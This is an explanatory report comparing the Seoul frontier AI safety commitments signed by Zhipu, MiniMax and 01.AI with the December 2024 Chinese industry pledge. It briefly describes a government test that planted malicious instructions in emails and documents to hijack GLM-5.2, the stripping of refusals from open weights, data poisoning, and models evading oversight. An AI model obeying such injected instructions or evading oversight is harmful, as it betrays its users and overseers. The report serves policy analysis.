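# Chinese AI companies' voluntary safety commitments: the Seoul commitments and the domestic pledge

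## What are voluntary AI safety commitments, and who is who in China?

A voluntary AI safety commitment is an AI developer's public promise to take certain precautions, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. No law requires the company to make the promise. Usually a government or an industry body brings companies together to sign as a group.

Chinese developers have signed two main sets of voluntary safety commitments. Zhipu AI, a Beijing company, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) when the UK and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including these three, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (the domestic pledge) under a Chinese industry alliance with close ties to the state. An expanded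 version of the pledge, the 2025 framework, followed in July 2025.

### A promise, a law, a standard, a treaty

A law applies to every company it covers, whether or not the company agrees to it, and a regulator or court can punish violations. California's SB 53, for example, sets transparency requirements for AI companies' safety documents and incident reporting. Few such laws exist so far. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that most risk-management initiatives for advanced AI remain voluntary. A company that breaks a purely voluntary promise normally faces only embarrassment and perhaps the loss of some customers.

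A standard is a technical document that sets out a uniform way to do a job. Standards often aren't binding until a law, a regulator or a contract refers to them. In February 2024, TC260, a committee within China's national standards body, issued one on testing the output of generative AI for bias, privacy violations and political content, among other things. This example comes from *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 survey of Chinese institutions that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes (AISIs), which are government bodies that test advanced models.

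A treaty binds states. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, are governments, and each must make rules for the chemical firms on its own territory.

Voluntary promises appeal to the UK and South Korea because they need only the company's consent. Neither country can legislate for what a company does in Beijing, and a treaty would need the Chinese government's consent. Critics immediately objected that the promises were only voluntary. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), answered that governments have long relied on voluntary promises for new technologies, including a set of AI principles that the White House championed in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the Seoul commitments, but added in the UK Government's *Historic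 first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

In practice, the categories overlap. For instance, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it is designed to help companies comply with the binding AI Act.

### Five terms

Frontier AI is general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced existing models. The governments at the first AI summit used nearly the same wording in 2023. The definition is relative, so a model can fall behind the frontier without getting any worse. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had about the same overall capability as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body. By June 2026, the best American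 models were more capable than that. On a literal reading, GLM-5.2 was not frontier AI, although it was probably the most capable model of its kind that anyone could download. The wording leaves room to argue that a safety promise doesn't cover such a model, though it would be odd for the promise to lapse for that reason.

A safety framework is a company's published document on how it will test for severe risks, what level of risk it will not accept, and what it will do if a model reaches that level. Meta's framework, for example, sorts models into three levels of risk. Meta releases a model rated "moderate" with suitable protections, does not release one rated "high", and stops developing one rated "critical".

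A threshold is the level at which a company says a model's risk would be intolerable unless reduced. OpenAI, for example, sets its highest threshold where a model could open "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm", and promises to halt further development there until its safeguards are good enough. Most thresholds, like this one, are defined in words. Aviation and nuclear power use explicit numerical limits on risk, but Bengio and colleagues note that AI safety frameworks typically do not. Companies therefore have considerable discretion in deciding when they have crossed their own thresholds.

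Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it do harm. In one test, CAISI had GLM-5.2 act as an office assistant in a simulated workplace and hid malicious instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents it handled. An automated system then kept searching for wordings that would get the model to follow the instructions.

Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training. CAISI, for example, downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own servers without sending any queries to Zhipu's. A malicious user can do the same and also remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The company cannot recall weights that other people have already copied. A promise to monitor users, or to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, therefore offers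 less protection for an open-weight model than for one that users can reach only through the company's own service.

### The summits, from Bletchley to Seoul

The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. China attended and joined the resulting declaration, along with 27 other countries and the EU (UK Government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). These governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and wrote that the developers of such models have a particularly strong responsibility for their safety. They resolved to cooperate and meet again but set no limits.

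South Korea and the UK held the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration on the first day, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement on the second. China did not sign either text. Both appear in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

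The Ministerial Statement was the more concrete of the two. The ministers said they would work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe. Their examples included a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors acquire chemical or biological weapons, and a model that could evade human oversight. They also recognised their growing role in promoting credible outside evaluation of the frontier models built in their countries.

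China took part in the summit but did not sign. According to the UK Government's closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Chinese representatives from government, academia, civil society and leading companies attended in Seoul in person, and China joined the safety discussions on the second day. The press release gives no reason for the missing signature. Nor can one be inferred from the list of 27 signatories, since Brazil and Ireland had also been at Bletchley and are also missing, although Ireland was covered by the EU's signature.

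On 21 May, Zhipu was one of sixteen companies that promised to set thresholds for their own models, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". A day later, 27 governments agreed to work on thresholds too, but Zhipu's home government, China, was not among them. China had also not signed the leaders' declaration, in which the signatories took note of the companies' commitments. The companies were due to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025.

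### The companies

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in Beijing in 2019. The company, now called Z.ai, has released its GLM series of language models since 2021. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, listing its shares in Hong Kong. CAISI puts its revenue for the previous year at $105 million.

MiniMax is a Shanghai start-up that makes language models, companion chatbots and the video generator Hailuo. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, founded 01.AI in Beijing in 2023. Its models are called Yi.

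DeepSeek and Alibaba signed the domestic pledge but not the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek, from Hangzhou, was little known abroad until January 2025, when it released an open model that ranked among the best in the world. Singer (2025) writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the model "sent shockwaves globally". Alibaba, also from Hangzhou, is a far bigger and older company that runs online shops, payment systems and cloud computing, and develops the Qwen family of models. AI is one of several businesses for Alibaba, while it is more or less the whole business of the other four companies.

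### The industry ministry's side

Two parts of the Chinese state matter most for these promises. One is the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which mainly works to build up Chinese industry. In April 2026, Du Guangda, a deputy director general there, listed five priorities for AI, with manufacturing as "the main battlefield". Stronger safety governance came fourth, according to SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* (2026), a bulletin for European readers on Chinese standards.

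The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under the ministry. Its experts publish articles that set out the ministry's view of current questions, and they contribute to policy and legislation. The institute has also evaluated other organisations' AI systems since 2018.

CAICT in turn leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), the body behind the domestic pledge, and runs its secretariat. The AIIA is formally a trade association, "driven by the market and dominated by companies". Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, found that 511 of its 567 named members were companies, but that state-owned enterprises and government members together made up nearly half of the vice-chairs. They concluded that the alliance's activities probably reflect the central government's priorities,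 even where the industry's priorities differ.

The alliance has also been a channel for public money. A small company called iDeepWise won the alliance's medical AI competition in 2018 and then received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and a 20 million yuan investment from a state-backed fund.

Those figures are old, but the ties have lasted. Wang Jiangping, a former vice minister of MIIT, chairs the alliance's strategic committee, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the alliance as "a part of CAICT". No law obliged a company to sign the domestic pledge, but these ties affect what "voluntary" means. A start-up that hopes for subsidies, or for a say in the next standard, may find it harder to decline an invitation from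 the alliance than one from London or Seoul.

### The Cyberspace Administration's side

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main censor of online content and also regulates AI. Companies must pass its review before offering generative AI products to the Chinese public. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* judged that if the Chinese state ever blocked a model over safety concerns, the CAC would probably make the decision.

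The CAC's authority comes from the Communist Party as much as from the state. It is both a Party office and a government agency, with a different name for each role, as DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* explains. It houses the secretariat of the Party commission on cybersecurity and digital policy, which Xi Jinping chairs. Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese digital policy at Leiden University, says in The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) that this gives the CAC "a direct line to the top leadership". China has no comprehensive AI law. Most of its binding rules are administrative measures on particular technologies, issued by the CAC and other authorities, and the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the CAC the clear leader in the field up to that point.

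The two sides are connected. The CAC, MIIT, the science ministry and the state planning commission led the group of institutions that set up the AIIA in October 2017. But the domestic pledge came from MIIT's side, and the power to keep a chatbot off the Chinese market lies mainly with the CAC. Keeping the pledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for passing the CAC's review.

### One word for safety and security

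The Chinese word 安全 (ānquán) covers both "safety" and "security", which English-language work on AI usually separates. Bengio and colleagues call an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction, and secure if it is resilient to technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of the model's code. In Chinese texts, readers often have to infer from context whether 安全 means safety, security or both.

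Translators differ on whether to translate 安全 as "safety" or "security". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the title of the February 2024 TC260 standard as "Basic Safety Requirements", while the official English version has "security". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* generally uses "safety/security" in the titles it translates. The Chinese name of the domestic pledge, 人工智能安全承诺, could likewise be translated as "AI Safety Commitments" or "AI Security Commitments". The English title of the 2025 framework, China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, uses both words.

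## What did Zhipu sign at Seoul, and which Chinese companies followed?

Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, a short text for companies that build frontier AI. It promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to build or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. MiniMax and 01.AI signed them in February 2025, and no other Chinese company is on the list of signatories.

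### The announcement

Nine of the sixteen companies in the announcement of 21 May 2024 were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Two were from South Korea (Naver and Samsung Electronics) and two from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute). The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, and Zhipu from China.

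The Chinese government took no part in the national leaders' session, held by video on 21 May. The hosts had invited China only to the ministers' meeting on 22 May, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS. That would explain why China did not sign the leaders' declaration, but not why it did not sign the ministers' statement.

The British hosts emphasized Zhipu's participation. In its press release, the UK Government named Zhipu and one other signatory before giving the full list, and presented the group as spanning "the world's two biggest AI powers". China Daily, a state-run English-language newspaper, also reported that Zhipu had signed. The Chinese authorities therefore probably weren't embarrassed by the signature, although one neutral sentence in a newspaper aimed at foreigners is weak evidence.

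### Why only Zhipu?

Singer reports that the organisers approached several Chinese companies before the summit because they realised the commitments would be worth much less without the world's second power in frontier AI. Only Zhipu signed. Singer does not name the companies that declined or give their reasons. The article suggests that their absence was "not necessarily due to lack of interest", but the organisers' approach is not evidence that the companies were interested.

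Zhipu's own explanation is a short statement by its chief executive, Peng Zhang, in the British press release. Zhang wrote that anyone pursuing artificial general intelligence had a "crucial responsibility" to make AI safe and to align it with human values. The statement does not mention thresholds, a safety framework or halting a model, and most of the companies that did not join the commitments could have endorsed it.

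Zhipu's investor backing doesn't explain the difference either. The Hindu reported on the day that Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and Xiaomi had all backed the company, but none of the four signed. Alibaba and Tencent develop large models themselves but did not promise, as Zhipu did, to set thresholds for them.

Singer suggests one possible motive when discussing the domestic pledge, which puts less weight on thresholds. The Chinese government wants to show that it embraces AI, partly because its earlier crackdown on technology companies did lasting economic damage, and it might see red lines as too restrictive. A company aware of this could well have hesitated to sign at Seoul, but that is a guess, and it doesn't explain why Zhipu signed.

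### Four more companies in February 2025

On 7 February 2025 the UK added four signatories: the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI, and the American companies Nvidia and Magic. This brought the total to twenty, three of them Chinese. The update history of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows no later change.

The new names appeared in an update to that web page. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) noticed the update the same day and asked the British technology ministry for comment, but got no reply. As a result, even less is known about how the two Chinese newcomers came to sign than about how Zhipu did.

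Both had signed the domestic pledge about six weeks earlier, on 24 December 2024. Singer wrote in January 2025 that China tends to launch its own version of an idea shortly before joining the international one. For example, it published its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before joining the Bletchley Declaration. If companies behave the same way, the domestic pledge may have made it politically safer to sign the Seoul commitments. But the approaching Paris summit is enough to explain a burst of signatures, and fourteen of the seventeen companies that signed the domestic pledge are still not on the Seoul list.

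The three that signed are all start-ups. Singer named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba as examples of Chinese developers with models at or near the frontier that January, and none of them is a signatory. So the number of Chinese signatories tripled, but the Seoul commitments still did not cover the Chinese models that most worried foreign governments at the time.

### The promise to publish a framework

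AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the full text in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text has a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes", and a few definitions at the end. Three of the promises are firmer than the rest: to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, to define verifiable thresholds, and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model. An outsider could, in principle, check whether a company had kept them.

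In the preamble, each company promises to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, in France, to show that it is keeping the commitments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) records that the summit opened on 10 February 2025. Zhipu therefore had almost nine months, while MiniMax and 01.AI had three days, including a weekend. The text sets no later date for companies that join late, so the deadline for these two was either unreasonably short or undefined.

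*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sums up the Seoul commitments as a promise to make "responsible scaling policies", Anthropic's name for documents that tie stronger precautions to more dangerous abilities. The promise changed little for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which already had such documents. The post describes it as far more real than almost any other commitment the companies could have made, and welcomes the fact that a Chinese company joined. But it complains that hardly anyone paid attention to what the existing documents said or whether the companies followed them.

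The Seoul text does little about that problem, because it names nobody to receive the frameworks, judge their quality or follow up with a company that fails to publish one. The French hosts of the Paris summit were not an obvious choice for the job, since French officials had told CSIS that safety would be only one of its five topics.

The preamble also allows companies to change their approaches, which "may evolve in the future" because the science is still developing. A company that makes a change will say so publicly and give its reasons. It can loosen a threshold as well as tighten it.

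It is unclear how far the permission goes. It applies to the companies' approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which include the promise not to deploy a model that is too dangerous. Read literally, the clause lets a company drop even that promise, provided it explains itself and still meets the broadly worded outcomes. It seems more natural to read the clause as covering methods and not the basic promises. On either reading, a company that changes its framework without saying so has broken its commitment, and anyone who kept a copy of the old version can detect the change.

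### The best practices

The signatories also affirm a list of "current best practices". They will:

- red-team their frontier models for severe and novel threats, using both their own staff and outsiders;
- work towards sharing information;
- invest in cybersecurity, and in safeguards against insiders, to protect unreleased model weights;
- give outsiders incentives to find and report problems;
- develop ways for users to tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated;
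- report publicly what their models can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate;
- prioritise research on the risks of frontier AI to society;
- build frontier AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges.

Some of these items are much firmer than others. Anyone can check whether a company pays people who report vulnerabilities, but almost any effort would count as working "toward information sharing". The list has no deadline of its own, and much of it was familiar by 2024. The UK Government describes the Seoul commitments as building on American companies' earlier voluntary commitments and on the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a set of guidelines for AI developers from the G7 countries. Seoul mainly added the procedure in the numbered paragraphs.

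### Outcome 1: assessing a risk and acting on it

To see how paragraphs I to V work, suppose a company is training a model that turns out to be unusually good at biology.

Under paragraph I, the company commits to assess the model's risks throughout its life, including before release. It considers what the model can do, where people will use it, how well the protections work, and what misuse it can foresee. The company commits to assess risks before and during training only "as appropriate", so it could finish a large training run before looking for dangerous abilities. The same phrase qualifies the use of test results, including those from independent evaluators, so a company can skip outside testing if it considers it inappropriate.

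"As appropriate" appears four times in the text with no indication of who decides what is appropriate, though in practice the company does.

The assessment before release matters most for open-weight models, which a company cannot recall. This is relevant to 01.AI, which MLex describes as a specialist in open-source language models. The text contains nothing specific on open-weight models. But it is foreseeable that someone will misuse such a model by removing its protections, so a company that tested it only with the protections in place would be reading paragraph I very narrowly.

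Under paragraph II, the company sets thresholds for intolerable risk, checks whether its model has crossed them, and monitors how close the model is to doing so. It should also explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations where the risk would be intolerable. The text contains no thresholds and does not list the severe risks they should cover. MLex (2024) noted on the day of the announcement that this work was still to come.

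Each company agreed to set its own red lines, so two companies could place theirs far apart and both comply. Some of the praise that the hosts collected for their press release makes this easy to miss. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, wrote that it was vital to reach international agreement on red lines, and welcomed the many parties "agreeing to set out such red lines". Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, wrote in the same release that thresholds need to be "interoperable", so that they protect other people as well as the company's own users, but signatories have no duty to make them so.

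They do have to set thresholds that somebody can check. According to the definitions, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." For the biology model, a company might write that the threshold is reached when untrained people, with the model's help, can complete steps towards making a pathogen that they could not complete with a search engine. Testers could run an experiment to measure this. If the company wrote instead that the model must not pose an unacceptable danger to public health, testers would have nothing to measure.

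Paragraph II plainly requires a company to assess whether its model has crossed the thresholds, which it can't do unless the thresholds can be checked. A company therefore has only a weak argument that checkable thresholds are merely desirable, even though the wording is "should", which is normally weaker than "will" in a document like this one.

Companies may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, its safeguards, the setting in which people use it, or a mixture of these. The choice can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. The biology model crosses a threshold based only on capabilities when it passes the test. But if the threshold is based on the remaining risk, the company can add a filter that blocks dangerous questions and conclude that the model is below the threshold. That may be reasonable for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but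 it is much less reasonable for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the filter.

Under Paragraph III, the company explains how it will choose protections and put them in place, such as changes to the system's behaviour and strong security for unreleased weights.

Under Paragraph IV, companies keep developing and deploying a model that reaches a threshold only if "they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Residual risks are those that remain after protections are applied. If no protection is good enough, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

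That is the strongest sentence in the text. It has no "as appropriate" qualifier or exception for commercial interests, and it covers developing a model as well as selling it. Bengio specifically welcomed it in the press release. Its weakness is that the company alone assesses its model against a threshold it chose, and may later move that threshold if it publishes its reasons.

SecurityWeek's *AI Companies Make Fresh Safety Promise at Seoul Summit* described the promise as "pulling the plug", which goes somewhat further than the wording. The text does not explicitly require a company to withdraw a model that people are already using. Arguably, though, continuing to offer a model counts as deploying it, in which case paragraph IV would require a company to shut down a dangerous service.

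In Paragraph V, the companies promise to keep investing in better risk assessment, thresholds and protections, and to take account of new standards and research. Without this promise, a company could publish a framework once and let it go out of date as its models improved.

### Outcomes 2 and 3: accountability and transparency

Under paragraph VI, the only paragraph in Outcome 2, the companies commit to following paragraphs I to V, keeping their internal governance under review, and assigning people and "sufficient resources" to the work. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote in the press release that the commitments "hold frontier AI developers accountable". That seems generous, because the accountability in paragraph VI is internal, with staff answering to managers and managers perhaps to a board. The text includes no penalty,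 no complaints procedure and no way to remove a company from the list. A year later, Concordia AI was more reserved, describing both the Seoul commitments and the domestic pledge as inherently limited because they are voluntary.

Outcome 3 covers openness to outsiders. Under paragraph VII, companies report publicly on how they are carrying out the first six paragraphs, with two exceptions. They may withhold information that would itself increase risk, such as a detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a weapon. They may also withhold sensitive commercial information if the harm from revealing it would be "disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company itself weighs that harm against the benefit. It could, for instance, withhold the size of its safety team on the ground that rivals would learn too much, and nobody outside would have the information needed to dispute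 it.

A company can use the exceptions in paragraph VII to leave details out of its safety framework, but not to justify publishing no framework at all. The promise to publish one is in the preamble, which has no exception for commercial secrets.

Under paragraph VIII, companies explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks, the framework, and the company's adherence to it. The words "if at all" mean that companies only have to disclose, so one that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. The requirement is still useful because a company may invite an evaluator to avoid admitting that it has never had one.

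### The passages on home governments

The text gives home governments a role in several places:

- In paragraph I, companies should consider evaluations by independent evaluators, "their home governments, and other bodies their governments deem appropriate".
- In paragraph II, they should define thresholds with input from trusted actors, "including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate".
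- Also in paragraph II, the thresholds should "align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party".
- In paragraph VII, companies should share details that they cannot publish with trusted actors, "including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate".

A home government is "the government of the country in which the organisation is headquartered". For Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, that is China's government.

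## What did seventeen Chinese companies promise in December 2024, and how does it differ from Seoul?

The seventeen companies promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models before release, protect their data and computer systems, tell the public about their models' limits, and research the risks of newer kinds of AI. The domestic pledge covers more models than the Seoul commitments and goes into more detail on data and infrastructure. But it leaves out the strongest promise Zhipu made at Seoul, which was to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

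### The signatories

The China AI Industry Alliance (2024), another English name for the AIIA, closed the pledge with a list of "the first companies to sign". The list gives registered names, and the English version translates some of them literally. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", 01.AI as "Zero One Everything" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu". Under their familiar names, the seventeen are:

- the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI;
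- the internet and technology groups Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei, Tencent and 360;
- the older AI companies iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime and Fourth Paradigm;
- the state-owned telecoms operators China Mobile and China Telecom.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine, and China Telecom signed through its AI subsidiary. Those two signatures might not cover the rest of each group, but this probably makes little practical difference because the pledge has no legal force.

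Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are the only companies on both this list and the Seoul list. Moonshot, Baichuan and ModelBest are on neither, although Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, lists all three with Zhipu as leading language-model start-ups. Their absence is hard to attribute to indifference, although talking about extreme risks commits a company to less than signing a pledge does. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, Baichuan's chief executive compared artificial general intelligence to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction, and Moonshot's raised the possibility of a model "possessing its own intentions".

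The list was broad even without those three. Concordia AI called the pledge the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had adopted.

### The six commitments

The pledge has a preamble and six numbered commitments, each a short paragraph. In the preamble, the companies promise to regulate themselves, accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", and use "high-level safety and security measures to support high-quality development". The last phrase is standard in Chinese policy documents.

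The Chinese wording helps clarify several passages. The 2025 framework repeats the preamble and the first five commitments almost unchanged, and Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity news site, carried it in Chinese and English. The companies hope to gain the trust of "the international community" in the English preamble but of "society" (社会信任) in the Chinese, which suggests that whoever prepared the English had foreign readers in mind.

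Under Commitment I, each company promises to put a named leader in charge of AI safety and security, set up a specialist team to assess risks, manage risk from development through to deployment, and "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines". These baselines are the pledge's closest equivalent to the thresholds in the Seoul commitments, but the two are not very similar. The Chinese phrase means safety risk baselines "that fit actual needs" (符合实际需求的安全风险基线), with no indication of whose needs. A baseline could be the level of risk that a company refuses to exceed, or just the minimum standard that its products normally meet. The pledge doesn't explicitly require a company to publish its baseline, make it checkable, or do anything in particular when a model fails to meet it.

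In Commitment I, companies also promise to adopt "appropriate safety measures" for open-source releases. The Chinese text is slightly more specific, tying the measures to the moment when a company open-sources a model. Its word for "appropriate" (相应) can also mean "corresponding", which suggests that the measures should match the risk. The Seoul commitments have no clause on open-source releases. Singer points out that Chinese products such as DeepSeek's compete especially well in open-source models.

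Under Commitment II, a specialist team red-teams each model before the company releases or updates it. This is one of the firmest promises in the pledge because it isn't qualified by "as appropriate" and covers updates as well as new models. Its weakness is its testing priorities, which for large models are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A team following that list might discover that a model gives the wrong dose of a drug but never test whether it could help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid. The list doesn't exclude other tests, but the commitment doesn't call for them.

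Commitment III covers data. Companies promise to detect and deal with data poisoning, in which someone slips doctored material into the training data so that the model learns a falsehood or a hidden behaviour. They also promise to encrypt the data they handle when running their services, and to restrict access to business secrets, personal information and files that users upload.

In the Chinese text, the last sentence of Commitment III is about confidential data: a model should not reveal one customer's secrets or uploaded files in its answers to somebody else. The English translation, "Prevent unauthorized outputs by AI models", is easy to misread as a promise to stop models from giving harmful answers of any kind. The sentence would not cover a recipe for a nerve agent unless the recipe came from a customer's private files.

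Commitment IV covers the software and hardware on which the companies' AI systems run. Companies monitor these systems and regularly carry out penetration tests, which are simulated attacks to find weak points. They "identify and report" vulnerabilities, though the recipient of these reports is not specified. They also prepare for security incidents with emergency procedures, clear responsibilities and a plan for improvements afterwards. Singer's remark that the pledge has more comprehensive requirements for "critical infrastructures" refers to the companies' own AI systems, not to, for instance, the electricity network.

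Under Commitment V, companies disclose their safety measures and describe each model's capabilities, suitable fields of use and limits. They also tell the public about potential risks, for example in the model's documentation or the service agreement. A company could therefore put its warnings in terms of service, which few people read.

In Commitment VI, the companies promise to advance "frontier safety and security research". This includes assessing risks such as bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in two new areas: agents (systems that use a language model to carry out tasks by themselves) and embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines). The companies also promise to share their findings publicly and to build AI that helps with society's most pressing challenges.

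Concordia AI singles out Commitment VI as the one that aligns with international priorities. That seems right for agents, and the phrase "uncontrollable elements" comes close to the worry about losing control of an AI system. But "frontier" here refers to new areas of application, whereas in the Seoul commitments it refers to the most capable general-purpose models. Commitment VI also doesn't mention deliberate misuse of a model, though the 2025 framework added a line on misuse in "high-risk scenarios".

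None of the six commitments has a deadline.

### Wording that is not in the pledge

At least one academic paper makes the pledge sound more demanding than it is. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) quotes it as promising to "perform continuous testing throughout the model's lifecycle", including "alignment checks", and to set up a "management mechanism" for "security vulnerabilities and other risks". Of these phrases, only "management mechanism" has a match in the English text of the pledge, where Commitment I mentions "risk management mechanisms".

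Differences in translation might explain the quoted words about vulnerabilities, which loosely resemble Commitment IV, but not the continuous testing or the alignment checks. The pledge ties testing to releases and updates. It applies "risk management" throughout a model's life, but that is a much vaguer duty, which a company could meet without testing the model again. Nothing in the pledge corresponds to "alignment checks", which would normally mean tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A reader who relied on these quotations would wrongly conclude that DeepSeek and Tencent had promised to keep checking their models' alignment after release.

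Zhang and colleagues' main argument does not depend on the quotations. They want Chinese regulators to require frontier safety policies. Under such a policy, a developer commits in advance to particular safeguards if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability. The pledge contains some parts of such a policy. Commitment I has a risk baseline and a process for dealing with risk, but it has no rule that crossing the baseline triggers the process.

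### The two texts side by side

The table compares the wording of the two texts, and the last column shows which one constrains a company more on each point.

| Point | Seoul commitments | Domestic pledge | Stricter text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier AI only | AI models in general | Pledge |
| Risks covered | "Severe risks", with no list | Data poisoning, leaks, attacks on infrastructure, bias, discrimination, "uncontrollable elements"; no mention of weapons | Seoul on catastrophes, pledge on everyday harms |
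| Thresholds | Company sets and explains them; an assessor should be able to tell when a model crosses one | Company sets "realistic" baselines; no duty to explain or publish them | Seoul |
| Duty to stop | No development or deployment if the company cannot keep risks below its thresholds | None | Seoul |
| Published framework | Yes, by the Paris summit of February 2025 | None; companies disclose their safety measures, with no deadline | Seoul |
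| Red-teaming | By staff and outsiders, for severe and novel threats | By a specialist team, before every release or update | Seoul on content, pledge on timing |
| Outside evaluation | Companies consider it "as appropriate" and disclose whether outsiders take part | None | Seoul, slightly |
| Security of model weights | Protection of unreleased weights, including against insiders | No specific promise; general infrastructure security | Seoul |
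| Data and infrastructure | General investment in cybersecurity | Encryption, access controls, penetration tests, incident plans, measures against data poisoning | Pledge |
| Open-source release | No specific clause; the thresholds apply | "Appropriate safety measures" | Seoul for severe risks, pledge for the rest |
| Role of government | Input on thresholds, evaluations and confidential details, mostly "as appropriate" | No mention | Seoul |
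| Who oversees | Nobody | Nobody in the text; the AIIA and CAICT in practice | Pledge, in practice |

The pledge is stricter mainly on matters affecting a company's customers and systems, such as leaked files, unreliable answers and hacked servers, while the Seoul commitments are stricter on dangers to the wider public. The Seoul commitments also include two smaller items missing from the pledge, which are incentives for outsiders who find faults and ways for users to tell whether audio or images are AI-generated.

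The domestic pledge commits a company to the same red-teaming for a modest model as for its best one. A text limited to frontier AI, like Seoul's, might have had very little effect on Megvii and SenseTime, which are best known for image recognition.

The row on government shows the opposite of what one might expect. The Seoul text gives home governments a role in several places, even though its signatories are mostly private companies from countries where the state keeps some distance from industry. The domestic pledge comes from a body under the guidance of a ministry but does not mention government. Perhaps the drafters saw no need to write down a relationship that every signatory already understood.

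That relationship is the main reason to think somebody may hold companies to the pledge. New America's *Translation*, an annotated version of an earlier AIIA pledge, lists Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and 360 among the alliance's vice-chairs at the time. All five later signed the December 2024 pledge, so the AIIA supervises some companies that have held senior positions in it. This could make the supervision gentler, but a company might also be embarrassed to neglect a promise made within an alliance it has helped lead.

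Singer recounts that in 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials drew up recommendations and a joint pledge on self-discipline, and that the recommendations became a foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the same happens again, the vague commitments of December 2024 could become binding rules. A company's lawyers would probably know about this precedent, although a single case is weak evidence. The Seoul commitments have no comparable route into Chinese law.

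### Did Seoul inspire the pledge?

Singer compared the two texts in January 2025, a month after the pledge appeared, and found "good reasons to believe" that the Seoul commitments had directly inspired it. Singer cited similar promises, sometimes identical language, and China's habit of launching a domestic version of an idea before joining the international one. Singer and two others also wrote in the later AI Frontiers article that the pledge closely mirrors the Seoul commitments, but that is not an independent opinion.

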